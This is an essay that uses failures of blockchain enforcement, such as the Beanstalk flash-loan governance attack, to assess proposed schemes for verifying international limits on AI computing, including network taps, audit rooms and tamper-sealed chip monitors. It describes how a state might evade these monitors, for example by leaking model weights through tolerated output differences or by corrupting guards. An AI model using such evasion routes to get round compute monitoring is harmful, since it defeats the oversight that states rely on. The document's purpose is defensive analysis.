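# What failures of trustless enforcement teach about verifying international AI agreements

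## What does it mean for enforcement to need no trusted party?

Trustless enforcement is enforcement by code, cryptography and incentives that should work without a trusted party, meaning a person or body that could break the rules, or let others break them, without the system stopping it. Supporters of blockchains call them trustless. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by a common procedure, so that no single owner keeps the record. The first one, Bitcoin, has run since 2009. Satoshi Nakamoto, a pseudonymous author, proposed it in *Bitcoin* (2008) to allow payments without banks. Later systems such as Ethereum extended the idea to many kinds of agreements.

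Two rival states that agreed to limit the computing they devote to artificial intelligence would have a related problem, because each would want proof that the other complied and neither would readily accept an umpire. Researchers have proposed cryptographic and automated schemes to supply that proof. Blockchains have enforced rules without a trusted party for some seventeen years, in public and under attack, and people have repeatedly found ways to take control of them or feed them false information. How much of that experience applies to states depends on what blockchains replaced, which is easiest to see in a single payment.

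### One transfer, from signature to settlement

When a customer pays through a bank, the bank confirms who is paying, checks the balance, decides which of two competing payments came first, and can reverse the result later. Nakamoto disliked reversal because banks that must mediate disputes can never make a payment completely final. It is harder to do without the bank's ordering of payments, because digital coins are easy to copy and a dishonest payer can promise the same coin to two people ("double-spending"). Somebody has to establish which promise came first. Nakamoto's solution was to announce every transaction to all participants and have them agree on one history.

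Ethereum reaches that agreement through deposits of money. Its documentation, in *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, describes the path of a transfer, which comes down to five steps:

1. The sender signs the transfer with a private key, a secret number that only the sender should hold. Software tests the signature and the balance. No clerk decides whether the sender may pay, and no clerk can help if a thief has the key.
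2. The signed transfer spreads from computer to computer and waits in lists of pending transactions. No single office receives it. Some discretion survives, because whoever assembles the next batch (a "block") chooses the contents and their order, and specialized firms arrange that order for profit.
3. Every 12 seconds a pseudo-random draw selects one validator to propose a block. Validators are participants that check and approve entries after depositing a bond, on Ethereum 32 units of its currency, ether. Because of the draw, nobody appoints the record-keeper.
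4. Other computers run every transaction in the block again, and a randomly drawn committee of validators votes on it. Nobody has to take the proposer's word.
5. Every 32 blocks or so, about six and a half minutes, there is a checkpoint. Validators vote on pairs of checkpoints, and when votes representing two-thirds of all deposited ether back a pair, the earlier checkpoint becomes final. No official can then reverse the transfer.

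To make two contradictory histories final, an attacker would need votes from two-thirds of the deposits for each, so the two groups of voters must overlap by at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Everyone in the overlap has signed contradictory votes, which the protocol punishes by slashing, the automatic seizure of some or all of a validator's deposit. A validator caught alone loses about 1% of its deposit, but validators caught in large numbers can lose all of it. Undoing a settled payment therefore costs at least a third of all the money on deposit.

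Enforcement without a trusted party is a conditional guarantee. *Part 2* of eth2book.info, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that the rule against reversing settlement is enforceable only while honest validators control over two-thirds of the deposits. Without that share, reversal is expensive but possible. A group with one-third can also stall settlement by refusing to vote with the rest, until an automatic drain on its deposits restores a working majority.

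Bitcoin uses computing power where Ethereum uses deposits, and its guarantee similarly depends on how much of that resource an attacker controls. Let *p* be the probability that an honest participant produces the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does. The probability that an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up is (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. Nakamoto allowed for the attacker's secret progress and calculated how long a payee should wait to keep the risk below 0.1%. The wait is 5 blocks against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, 24 blocks at 30%, and 340 at 45%. At 50%, no wait is long enough. Even then, the attacker could only take back their own payments, because honest participants would still reject invented coins or a forged signature.

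Both designs thus depend on how a majority behaves instead of on a named institution. If the majority turns hostile, people have to intervene. Ethereum's documentation suggests that honest validators could keep extending the minority's version of the record, urge exchanges to do the same, and forcibly remove the attacker and destroy the attacker's deposit. The documentation describes this flexibility as a strength, and it may well be one, but it still requires someone to decide who the attacker is.

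### What people built on top

Most of the well-known failures happened in systems built on this base layer. Their basic building block is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and acts according to its code. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, compares a smart contract to a vending machine. Once the contract is running, no user controls it, nobody can delete it by default, and its actions are irreversible.

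Blockchain projects need to fix their programs and spend their funds, so many added a way to vote. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organizations, describes the usual procedure. The project issues tradable tokens, generally with one vote each. A holder with enough tokens submits a proposal, the system records everyone's holdings at a set moment, and voting runs for a fixed period. If a majority approves and turnout reaches a minimum, the change takes effect, in some projects automatically. Votes are assigned by token because a blockchain shows only pseudonymous addresses, and one person can create any number of them. In a governance attack, someone takes control of a system by using this procedure for changing its rules.

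A simpler arrangement is k-of-n approval, which requires signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties before an action can proceed. With four of seven, a common choice, the signers can still act if three keys are lost, but anyone who steals four keys, or a government that can pressure four signers, has full control.

Bridges and oracles supply a blockchain with facts it does not record. A bridge releases assets on one blockchain after receiving a report of an event on another, typically that someone has locked up equivalent assets there. *Bridges*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, calls a bridge "trusted" if it relies on an outside group of verifiers and "trustless" if it relies on the validators of the two chains it joins. An oracle reports facts from outside a blockchain to programs on it. According to *Oracles*, in the same documentation, validators can settle only yes-or-no questions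 about data already on the chain, such as whether the owner of an account signed a transaction. If each validator's computer looked up an exchange rate for itself, the answers would differ and the validators could not agree. An oracle avoids this by recording one answer for all of them to use. The validators then agree on what the oracle recorded, but that record may be false, and *Oracles* acknowledges that relying on the operators undermines the "trustless" aspect of the contracts.

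### Four jobs under one word

Enforcing a rule involves recording facts, checking them, judging whether they amount to a violation, and imposing a consequence. People discussing "trustless" systems tend to treat these as one job, partly because they are one job in the best-designed case, slashing. *Oracles* gives crop insurance by smart contract as an example of a program that needs outside data, so in that case recording the facts is separate from the other jobs.

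| Job | A validator signs two contradictory votes | A contract insures a farmer against drought |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the fact | The signed votes are themselves the record | Oracle operators report the weather |
| Checking it | Any computer can test the signatures | Computers can test who sent the report, but not whether it rained |
| Judging it | The protocol defines such a pair of votes as a violation | The program compares the report with a threshold that its authors chose |
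| Imposing a consequence | The protocol seizes a bond it already holds | The program pays out money it already holds |

A limit on AI computing looks much more like the drought. What chips are doing inside a building is a fact about the world, and validators can't learn it from a ledger, however many of them are honest. The fourth row is also a problem, because a program can hold a state's assets in advance only if the state has agreed to deposit them.

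### Has trust shrunk, or moved?

Nakamoto's paper ends by claiming "a system for electronic transactions without relying on trust". Other advocates have defended a weaker and more plausible claim. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract", argued from cost. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, pointed to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. They charged several hundred dollars for a certificate when the security software itself cost a few dollars. Removing such a party is a large gain where mathematics can replace it. But Szabo also granted that no protocol is fully free of trusted parties, and that designers more often replace one complicated institution with some simpler ones plus mathematics. He also endorsed the useful practice of reading "trusts" as "is vulnerable to" wherever a design is said to trust someone.

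Some people still pursue the stronger ambition. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* reported in late 2025 that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and two co-authors were calling on developers to rely on mathematics and consensus instead of people or platforms.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the whole description is wrong. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019), he wrote that blockchains shift some trust from people and institutions to software, protocols and computers, and that when that trust proves misplaced "there is no recourse". Control can also become centralized again. Bitcoin had only a few major miners (its block producers), and one company made most of their hardware. And people can always step outside the system to change it, as Ethereum's community did after the 2016 theft from an investment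 fund called The DAO. Kevin Werbach's *Siren Song* traces the trouble to immutability, which lets these systems generate trust without a central authority but sometimes turns their weaknesses into catastrophes.

Part of Schneier's case concerns consumers who lose their passwords, which matters little to a state with a competent security service. He also understates the difference between a bank's assurance and a signature that anyone can recheck. His points about recourse and hidden central control are harder to answer. David Rosenthal's *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023) adds a practical reason why insiders persist. All software has flaws, and an attacker who learns of one before it is fixed will exploit it. So a few trusted developers must know about the flaw first and distribute the fix without revealing its purpose.

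Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, had earlier raised a different objection in *The blockchain paradox* (2016). He starts with strangers who would both gain from a trade but cannot trust each other to deliver. Societies usually solve this with a third party, such as a court or a bank, that forces both sides to perform. The enforcer may abuse its position, but competition or accountability restrains it. A blockchain replaces the enforcer with a network, but people still write the rules that the network enforces. In Bitcoin, those people were a core team of developers and the handful of people who ran the large mining pools. Competition from rival versions restrains them only weakly, because everyone wants to be on the network that everyone else uses. That leaves accountability, through a board or something like it. Lehdonvirta concludes of blockchain governance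 that "once you master it, you no longer need it," because participants who already trust a board to make the rules could also let it enforce them by conventional means.

The argument about rule-making is sound, and Szabo's essay doesn't contradict it. But the conclusion goes too far, at least for states, because a state can trust a body to make rules without trusting it to enforce them. Two governments might accept a joint commission that amends a treaty slowly, openly and by unanimous consent, and still refuse to let its staff move freely through their data centers and report whatever they like.

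Advocates and critics of trustless systems disagree partly about what counts as part of the system. The encyclopedia entry *Trust / trustless* distinguishes a narrow sense, in which a trustworthy system is secure and free of bugs, from a broad sense that also includes the people and institutions who build and run it. Advocates have the stronger case in the narrow sense, and critics in the broad one. The broad sense is the relevant one for a treaty, because an adversary state would attack whichever part was weakest.

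### Carrying a failure over to states

Whether a particular blockchain failure threatens an AI agreement turns on three questions:

- Does the AI scheme contain the component that failed?
- Would a state have the motive and the means to exploit it?
- Is there a safeguard that the failed system lacked?

If the component is missing, the failure does not recur. We should expect the failure again if the component is present, a state could profit from exploiting it, and nothing new prevents this. Many cases fall in between. For example, attackers have captured blockchain projects by buying voting tokens on the open market. Nobody can buy a treaty partner's vote on an exchange, but a treaty also has an amendment procedure, which a state may find other ways to manipulate. The failure would then recur in a different form.

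The answers depend heavily on how blockchains differ from treaties. Nakamoto's participants need no identity and come and go at will, whereas the parties to a treaty are few and known. Fake addresses are therefore not a problem for a treaty, but it also can't rely on a large honest majority. Two-thirds of many thousands of validators is a meaningful safeguard, while between two states no majority leaves either of them out. A ledger shared by a few governments would resemble a "private" blockchain, a record with a list of authorized writers, which Schneier dismissed as old technology under a new name. Ahmed Amer, a computer engineer, took the other side in *Why Private Blockchains Are Interesting*. Whether to call the ledger a blockchain matters little. In a later interview, *Bruce Schneier on the Crypto/Blockchain Disaster*, Schneier said the hash chain, blockchain's tamper-evident data structure,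 is useful on its own, and states could use it that way.

Chips are also physical objects that a state can hide, move or open up, whereas a validator can run a transaction again to check it. Szabo was hopeful about hardware that reports which program it is running, but noted that its users would still have to trust the manufacturer.

Blockchains are subject to courts. According to Rosenthal's page, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of the Tornado Cash payment-mixing service, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. No such court has authority over the parties to an arms agreement, so a treaty would lack a backstop that blockchains have.

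A government's stakes also differ from those of someone attacking Bitcoin. Nakamoto expected even an attacker with most of the computing power to find honesty more profitable, since cheating would destroy the value of the attacker's own coins. A government that hopes for a military advantage may accept a large financial loss to get it. But it may also fear exposure far more than an anonymous thief does, so the difference does not always make enforcement harder.

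The public record of failures doesn't show how often trustless enforcement fails. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 incidents on four blockchains, chosen because something had gone wrong or nearly had. They did not compare these with the number of organizations and votes that had no trouble, and 28 incidents among fifty organizations would be a far worse record than 28 among fifty thousand. Some attacks may also be missing from the record, since researchers have designed vote-buying schemes that would leave no visible trace. *Bridges* reports that bridges account for the three largest thefts in blockchain finance, but this describes the size of the losses rather than how often bridges fail.

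## How could rival states check limits on AI computing?

A limit on AI has to apply to something an outsider can count. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but training and running the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which are physical, expensive, and made through a supply chain with few companies. Most proposals therefore regulate compute, meaning the processing that AI chips do or the stock of chips able to do it.

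In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined three goals an agreement might have: knowing where the chips are, knowing that nobody is using known chips for a training run above an agreed size, and knowing that the model a state submits for safety tests is the one it really uses. They preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

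*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, gives examples of more demanding limits. States might allow only approved models to run, even inside the companies that made them, and might forbid some uses of approved models, such as covert influence campaigns. The prover (the state that owns the hardware) would have to show the verifier (the state or body that checks it) what the chips computed, because nobody can verify rules like these by counting chips.

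Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims, all of which have to be true:

- The prover's declared computations happened as declared.
- Those computations followed the rules.
- The prover's known chips did no other large computations.
- The prover has no large stock of hidden chips.

A state that intends to cheat will target whichever claim the verifier is worst at checking. Baker and colleagues also consider only computing jobs that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, so a smaller violation might escape even a perfect version of their scheme.

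### Cheating and spying

An inspector with free access to a data center could catch most cheating there, but could also steal the models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political problem for some agreements. The tradeoff is worse for AI than for older weapons because a thief can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out, but knowing a base's location does not give anyone a bomb.

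Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all its companies to hide a violation, the verifier is a government working with all its companies to steal secrets, and both employ some of the best hackers in the world. Both still want to avoid detection, since a state willing to cheat openly could leave the agreement instead. The system therefore only has to make cheating likely to be detected, not impossible.

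By late 2026 diplomats were still far from an agreement on verifying limits to AI computing. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump's preferred name for AI), with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a direct line for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these commitments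 limits computing. Researchers are further along than negotiators. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

### Recording everything, checking a little

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In Cankaya's design, simple devices record everything a group of AI servers sends and receives, and more complicated machines later check a small random sample.

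Suppose a customer asks an AI model a question, and the question and answer travel to and from the servers through the same cable. A network tap, a device that observes the data passing through, is attached to that cable. The tap cuts the stream into slices without interpreting the traffic or finding where one answer ends and the next begins. For each slice, it computes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record without revealing it. If anyone later changes a single character in the slice, the fingerprint no longer matches.

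The verifier receives only the commitments. The prover receives an identical copy of the outgoing signal and recomputes the commitments from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has not leaked anything else. The two states use their own clocks to time each commitment, because a tap that sent exact times could hide information in the last digits.

The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing which slices belong to which piece of work. At this point the verifier holds a long series of numbers it cannot interpret, but the prover can no longer change its past traffic data undetected. This is close to the tamper-evident record that Schneier considered the useful part of blockchain technology.

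The check can come days or years later, and it takes place in an isolated audit room inside the prover's data center:

1. The verifier picks some commitments at random and sends the list into the room through a one-way optical link.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work. If the traffic is missing or does not fit its commitment, the prover has failed the check outright.
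3. At least three small clusters of machines receive identical copies. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster reassembles the question and answer and performs a recomputation, running the declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result.
4. Each cluster screens the work against the rules. It might ask whether the chips were training a model or answering questions, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the answer served a forbidden use.
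5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both states, and by default it is no more than the list of commitments that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Arms-control researchers have built a similar small-scale system called CIVET, which analyzes radiation readings from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer.

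Requiring both sides' machines to agree on the verdict in the last step protects the prover, because the verifier's machines can't slip a secret into the verdict unless the prover's machines produce the same one. It also lets the prover's machines block a true accusation, but only by disagreeing, which the verifier would notice. Cankaya leaves it to politics to decide who then investigates, and a state could exploit that gap.

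A verifier can also recheck old records with better software. Someone planning to cheat would have to guess what future screening programs will detect, which is much harder than evading today's.

#### How much a sample can show

If a share *p* of the records hides a violation and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who cheats in 1% of records. With 3,000 checks, it has the same chance of catching one who cheats in 0.1%. For a given *p*, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center, whereas Ethereum's validators rerun every transaction.

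This arithmetic assumes that the records are complete and that a check always detects a violation in the record it examines. Sampling also works better for rules about bulk activity. A forbidden training run takes an enormous number of computations, so a sample will probably include one of them. But if the violation is a single dangerous answer among a million harmless ones, 3,000 checks would find it about 0.3% of the time. Cankaya asks readers to say what scale of hidden activity would matter, and the method's value depends on their answer.

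Recomputation also has to give exactly the same result. This is hard because AI chips add long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order changes the last digits through rounding. A model may then output a different word. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the prover logs the type of chip, the model's weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips handled together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but did not try to make it fast.

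### Doing without a shared chip

The boldest claim in Cankaya's draft is that, optical and other analog parts aside, "no digital part of the system needs to be mutually trusted". Cankaya has good reason to want this, because there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic device contains no hidden weakness. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust but, by Cankaya's account, failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

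Each state brings its own machines and trusts only those. Glass optical parts connect the machines. One such part is a splitter, a pair of glass fibers fused together so that the light in one continues into both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. Splitters give every machine the same input and let each state see everything the other receives. Other optical parts allow light to travel in only one direction.

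The prover might still worry that the verifier's tap is hiding a message in the exact timing or color of its light. The signal therefore passes through a device belonging to the prover, which converts it into electricity and then back into new light with its own timing. The prover could use this device to alter the commitments, so another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

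Even a state's own AI chips are too complicated to be safe from a hostile government. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer supervise them. It gives the AI chip the question, withholds the answer the prover claims to have obtained, and compares the two answers itself. A corrupted chip can't fake a match without access to the prover's answer.

All this is clever, and I think the claim holds up as far as it goes. But "no shared chip" is much weaker than "no trusted party". Cankaya says openly that physical security is a prerequisite, and the design still relies on:

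- optical parts that both states can inspect, and can pull out for a laboratory examination at short notice;
- a continuous watch on the perimeter, on the cables, and on who enters the building and what they touch, using cameras, sensors and perhaps vetted guards of different backgrounds;
- random inspections of the optical parts, the sensors, any seals, and the origin of each device;
- enclosures, filters and jamming equipment that stop servers from communicating by radio or through the power lines.

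Guards who let the prover lay an extra cable would defeat the system without breaking its cryptography. They are the kind of trusted party that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary, although two states that watch each other's guards are in a better position than one state relying on its own. The design also does not address undeclared data centers, the subject of the last of the four claims that Baker and colleagues list.

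Nobody has assembled the system, but many of the parts are on sale because stock exchanges and armies already record network traffic. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp trading data in Frankfurt. Researchers have also computed fingerprints at the speeds of fast networks. It is still an open question how to install the taps securely or how to power the audit room without opening a route for leaks. Cankaya aims for a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%.

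### A gateway for the whole data center

The tap has the most detailed design of any part of this system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that sits where a data center's network meets the outside world.

A commitment locks in a record of what passed through the cable, but ordinary traffic can still carry a hidden message. Many values in network traffic can be set freely, such as the numbers that label a connection, and a prover could encode a message in them. The gateway replaces these values with random ones and sends the traffic on at fixed intervals, so that the prover can't encode a message in the timing either.

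Whoever chooses the random values could hide a message in them, so the two states generate them jointly, using a method for flipping a coin between players who distrust each other. Each state's device picks a number and sends a commitment to it. The devices reveal their numbers only after both have committed, and the gateway then combines them. Neither state can steer the result, because neither knows the other's number when it picks its own.

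Keeping the records looks affordable. For a data center with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. These estimates rest on very wasteful assumptions, so the real figure could be far lower.

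A commitment's fingerprint hides a record only if nobody can guess the record and test the guess against the fingerprint. A verifier with one specialized chip might work out passages of fewer than about seven tokens within a month, so the paper recommends sending at least ten tokens at a time or having each fingerprint cover more traffic.

The gateway has two larger gaps. First, it makes the results of a hidden computation harder to get out of the building, but doesn't stop the computation. Second, a prover could still hide information in a model's answers wherever the checkers tolerate small differences between the original and the recomputation. In the worst case, according to Cankaya and colleagues, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would close most of the second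 gap, so the gateway depends on progress in another part of the system. A treaty that adopted the gateway without exact recomputation would pay for an expensive safeguard and still let information leak out through the answers.

So far, the team has run a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed with a reprogrammed network switch, but they assumed that one party owns and trusts the device. The team estimates that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

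### A guarantee at the chip

A different approach is to put the monitor beside the AI chip. A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed tamper-protected processor that checks or limits what an AI chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip, or a group of chips, in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything outside the enclosure.

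The guarantee processor monitors all data and instructions that enter or leave the chip and can sign statements about them. Processors on many chips can combine their statements into one, such as a statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. The verifier learns that the total was under the limit without learning the total. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key used to sign these statements and could also destroy the chip.

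States could use such a device in two ways. Under a verification-based agreement, devices only report on compliance, and governments decide how to respond to violations. Under a ruleset-based agreement, devices block prohibited computations. Even a powerful state could not easily leave a ruleset-based agreement, because its existing chips would still enforce the rules, but it could leave gradually by manufacturing chips without the processor. Because the devices can block computations, whoever controls the rules could also use them as a weapon, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that several major states should have to approve any change to the rules.

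| | Cankaya's design | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the monitor | On cables, outside the servers | Beside the AI chip, in a sealed enclosure |
| Data it can observe | Traffic into and out of a group of servers | Everything entering or leaving each chip |
| Device that both states must trust | None with digital electronics | The guarantee processor |
| Ability to block a computation | No | Yes, if the agreement includes it |
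| Use with existing chips | Yes, by adding taps | Possible for early versions, with weaker security |

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to "act as a trusted third party" between states. They propose to earn that trust by publishing the design, putting the factories under international supervision, and having experts take samples apart. But Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on processors that two rival states could both trust.

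On present evidence, Cankaya's argument is stronger for the next few years. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing four million high-end AI chips would cost around $120 billion. But locked chips have an advantage over taps, because if every advanced chip blocked forbidden computations, a state couldn't run them even in a hidden data center.

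Petrie and colleagues' device is still a proposal, and they expect strong physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years. Some of what it needs already exists, including open designs for security chips. Early versions might use network cards as guarantee processors, with only locks, seals and cameras for physical security. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

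### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues doubt that states should bet on any single device. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims by itself:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps;
- sensors that measure things like power use, to reveal chips working harder than the declared computations require;
- whistleblower programs;
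- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

A cheating state would have to get past all of these layers. They give more protection if they fail separately, and Baker and colleagues describe them as largely independent. I am a little more cautious about the taps and the sensors, because both are foreign equipment in a building that the prover controls, and a prover that could corrupt the guards might defeat both at once.

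The last three layers depend on people, which makes them the furthest from trustless enforcement, but they are the only ones that states could use soon. Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 interviews with experts, concluded that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology and have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower program is less likely to expose a violation that needs twenty loyal officers than one that needs thousands of engineers. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centers without the other state's permission, but they struggle to convince third parties without exposing their sources.

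Scher and Thiergart reached a compatible conclusion in 2024. Most of the technical methods they surveyed needed years of research, but governments could often allow inspections instead. A state that lets foreign inspectors in to count chips and install cameras needs less cryptography to show that it is complying.

### What existing hardware can support

The Harack report concludes that states could verify many AI agreements today, some of them with existing hardware, but these are mostly agreements to cooperate, such as by pooling resources for a shared project. It concludes that states could not verify rules about what data centers compute if they tried now, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, it rates the prospects for verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after that effort.

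Harack and colleagues reached this answer under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across scattered sites and that agreements will have to cover military secrets. They describe two ways to verify computations. One uses the trusted execution environments in some current AI chips, which are protected areas that report which program they are running. This would be quick to introduce, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The other makes commitments to network traffic, much as Cankaya's taps do. Focused teams might build the equipment within months, though Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using it at scale are unknown.

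Both routes end in a neutral data center that the states build and guard together, where programs examine the prover's data and release only the results. Cankaya instead puts the audit room in the prover's own building, so that secrets never have to leave it. A shared facility leaves only one place to protect, but a single break-in could expose everyone's secrets. A leak from one audit room does less damage, but every data center needs its own, so there are many more rooms to guard.

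Some of the missing tools are starting to be developed. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype for recomputing AI outputs and early measurements of the power signatures of AI chips. Many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use, and trusted execution environments were still unsuited to the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, were getting faster, and Cankaya would use them instead of the audit room if they become practical.

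Even if all of it worked, the states would have to rely on somebody:

| Design | Whom the states must trust | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's taps and audit room | Guards and inspectors from both sides | Keeping every connection on a tapped cable and every device in its place |
| | Each state's own engineers and suppliers | Building machines that the other state can't take over |
| | The third party in the audit room | Giving an honest result when the two states' machines disagree |
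| Secure Gateway Device | The people who monitor the building | Making sure that data has no other way out |
| FlexHEG | Designers, factories and their inspectors | Producing a processor with no hidden functions and an enclosure that resists a government |
| | Whoever approves updates | Not changing the rules for their own benefit |
| Neutral data center | Its joint operators and guards | Running only the agreed programs and leaking nothing |
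| Whistleblowers and interviews | The prover's own staff | Telling the truth to foreigners under pressure from their government |
| National intelligence | The agency that makes the accusation | Reporting honestly on evidence that it may refuse to show |

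## Who can change the rules?

Any device that enforces limits on AI training will need software updates, because AI methods change and the first version will have bugs. Somebody has to approve those updates, and whoever can approve a repair can also approve a version with weaker limits, or with limits that apply only to a rival.

Suppose a device permits a computation only if it satisfies a set of rules *R*, and accepts new rules only through an update procedure *U*. Anyone who can satisfy *U* can replace *R*, so even perfect enforcement of *R* gives no protection against them. Adding another safeguard to *R* doesn't help, since they can delete it in the next update.

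One option is to make the rules permanent. Blockchain developers tried this with the investment fund The DAO, whose code nobody could alter. *Be Careful What You Vote For* recounts how the theft of about $50 million from the fund in 2016 convinced people that bugs they couldn't fix were too risky. Later projects let token holders vote on code changes as well as spending, which made the code "Immutable In Name Only".

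### A majority that lasted seconds

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a coin called the Bean, which its designers meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money received votes, and a large enough vote could replace any part of Beanstalk's program. According to Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, a proposal normally took effect after a full voting period, but an emergency procedure let it take effect immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

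The emergency procedure counted votes from the deposits in the system at that moment, so money that had arrived seconds earlier counted as much as money that had been there for months. Anyone on Ethereum can briefly control a huge sum through a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because the transaction is void if the repayment fails.

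On April 17, 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1.04 billion in this way, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. The attacker used the money to buy roughly 79% of the votes, approved a proposal that handed over Beanstalk's assets, and repaid the loan in the same transaction.

The 24-hour wait had given people a chance to object, but the attacker had disguised the plan as a donation to Ukraine. The founders noticed the plan and thought it odd. "We designed the governance structure to be secure against any arbitrary attack," one of them, Benjamin Weintraub, said afterwards, quoted in TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt*.

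The usual figure for the loss is $182 million (Morris, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, 2022), which includes Beans that lost about 90% of their value after the attack. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft of users' other assets at about $77 million.

At a public meeting that evening, someone asked whether the attacker had broken the law or had simply used the voting procedure. After a long pause, Weintraub answered that it was certainly a crime. He was probably right, but nothing in the program distinguished a crime from a legitimate use of the procedure. As Stephens points out, the attack met every condition in the emergency procedure, and the code ran as written.

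The usual fix is to count votes from a record made before voting opens. Weintraub admitted that "it's not technically hard to fix, it just wasn't part of the protocol". Users had warned the founders about this kind of attack months earlier. But an earlier record excludes only borrowed votes. Stephens notes that the loan only made the attack cheap, since anyone with a large enough deposit could have done the same without one.

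Weintraub also insisted that the founders "aren't in charge", although their team had just paused the program and switched off voting. In its relaunch plan a month later, Beanstalk Farms (2022) gave control to nine people as a "temporary security measure". Beanstalk Farms' *BFP-73*, the proposal that set up this group, required five of the nine to sign any change. The group was to carry out the token holders' votes unless an attack had distorted the voting, so five members could decide whether a vote was genuine.

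### Deceived voters, absent voters, deceived officials

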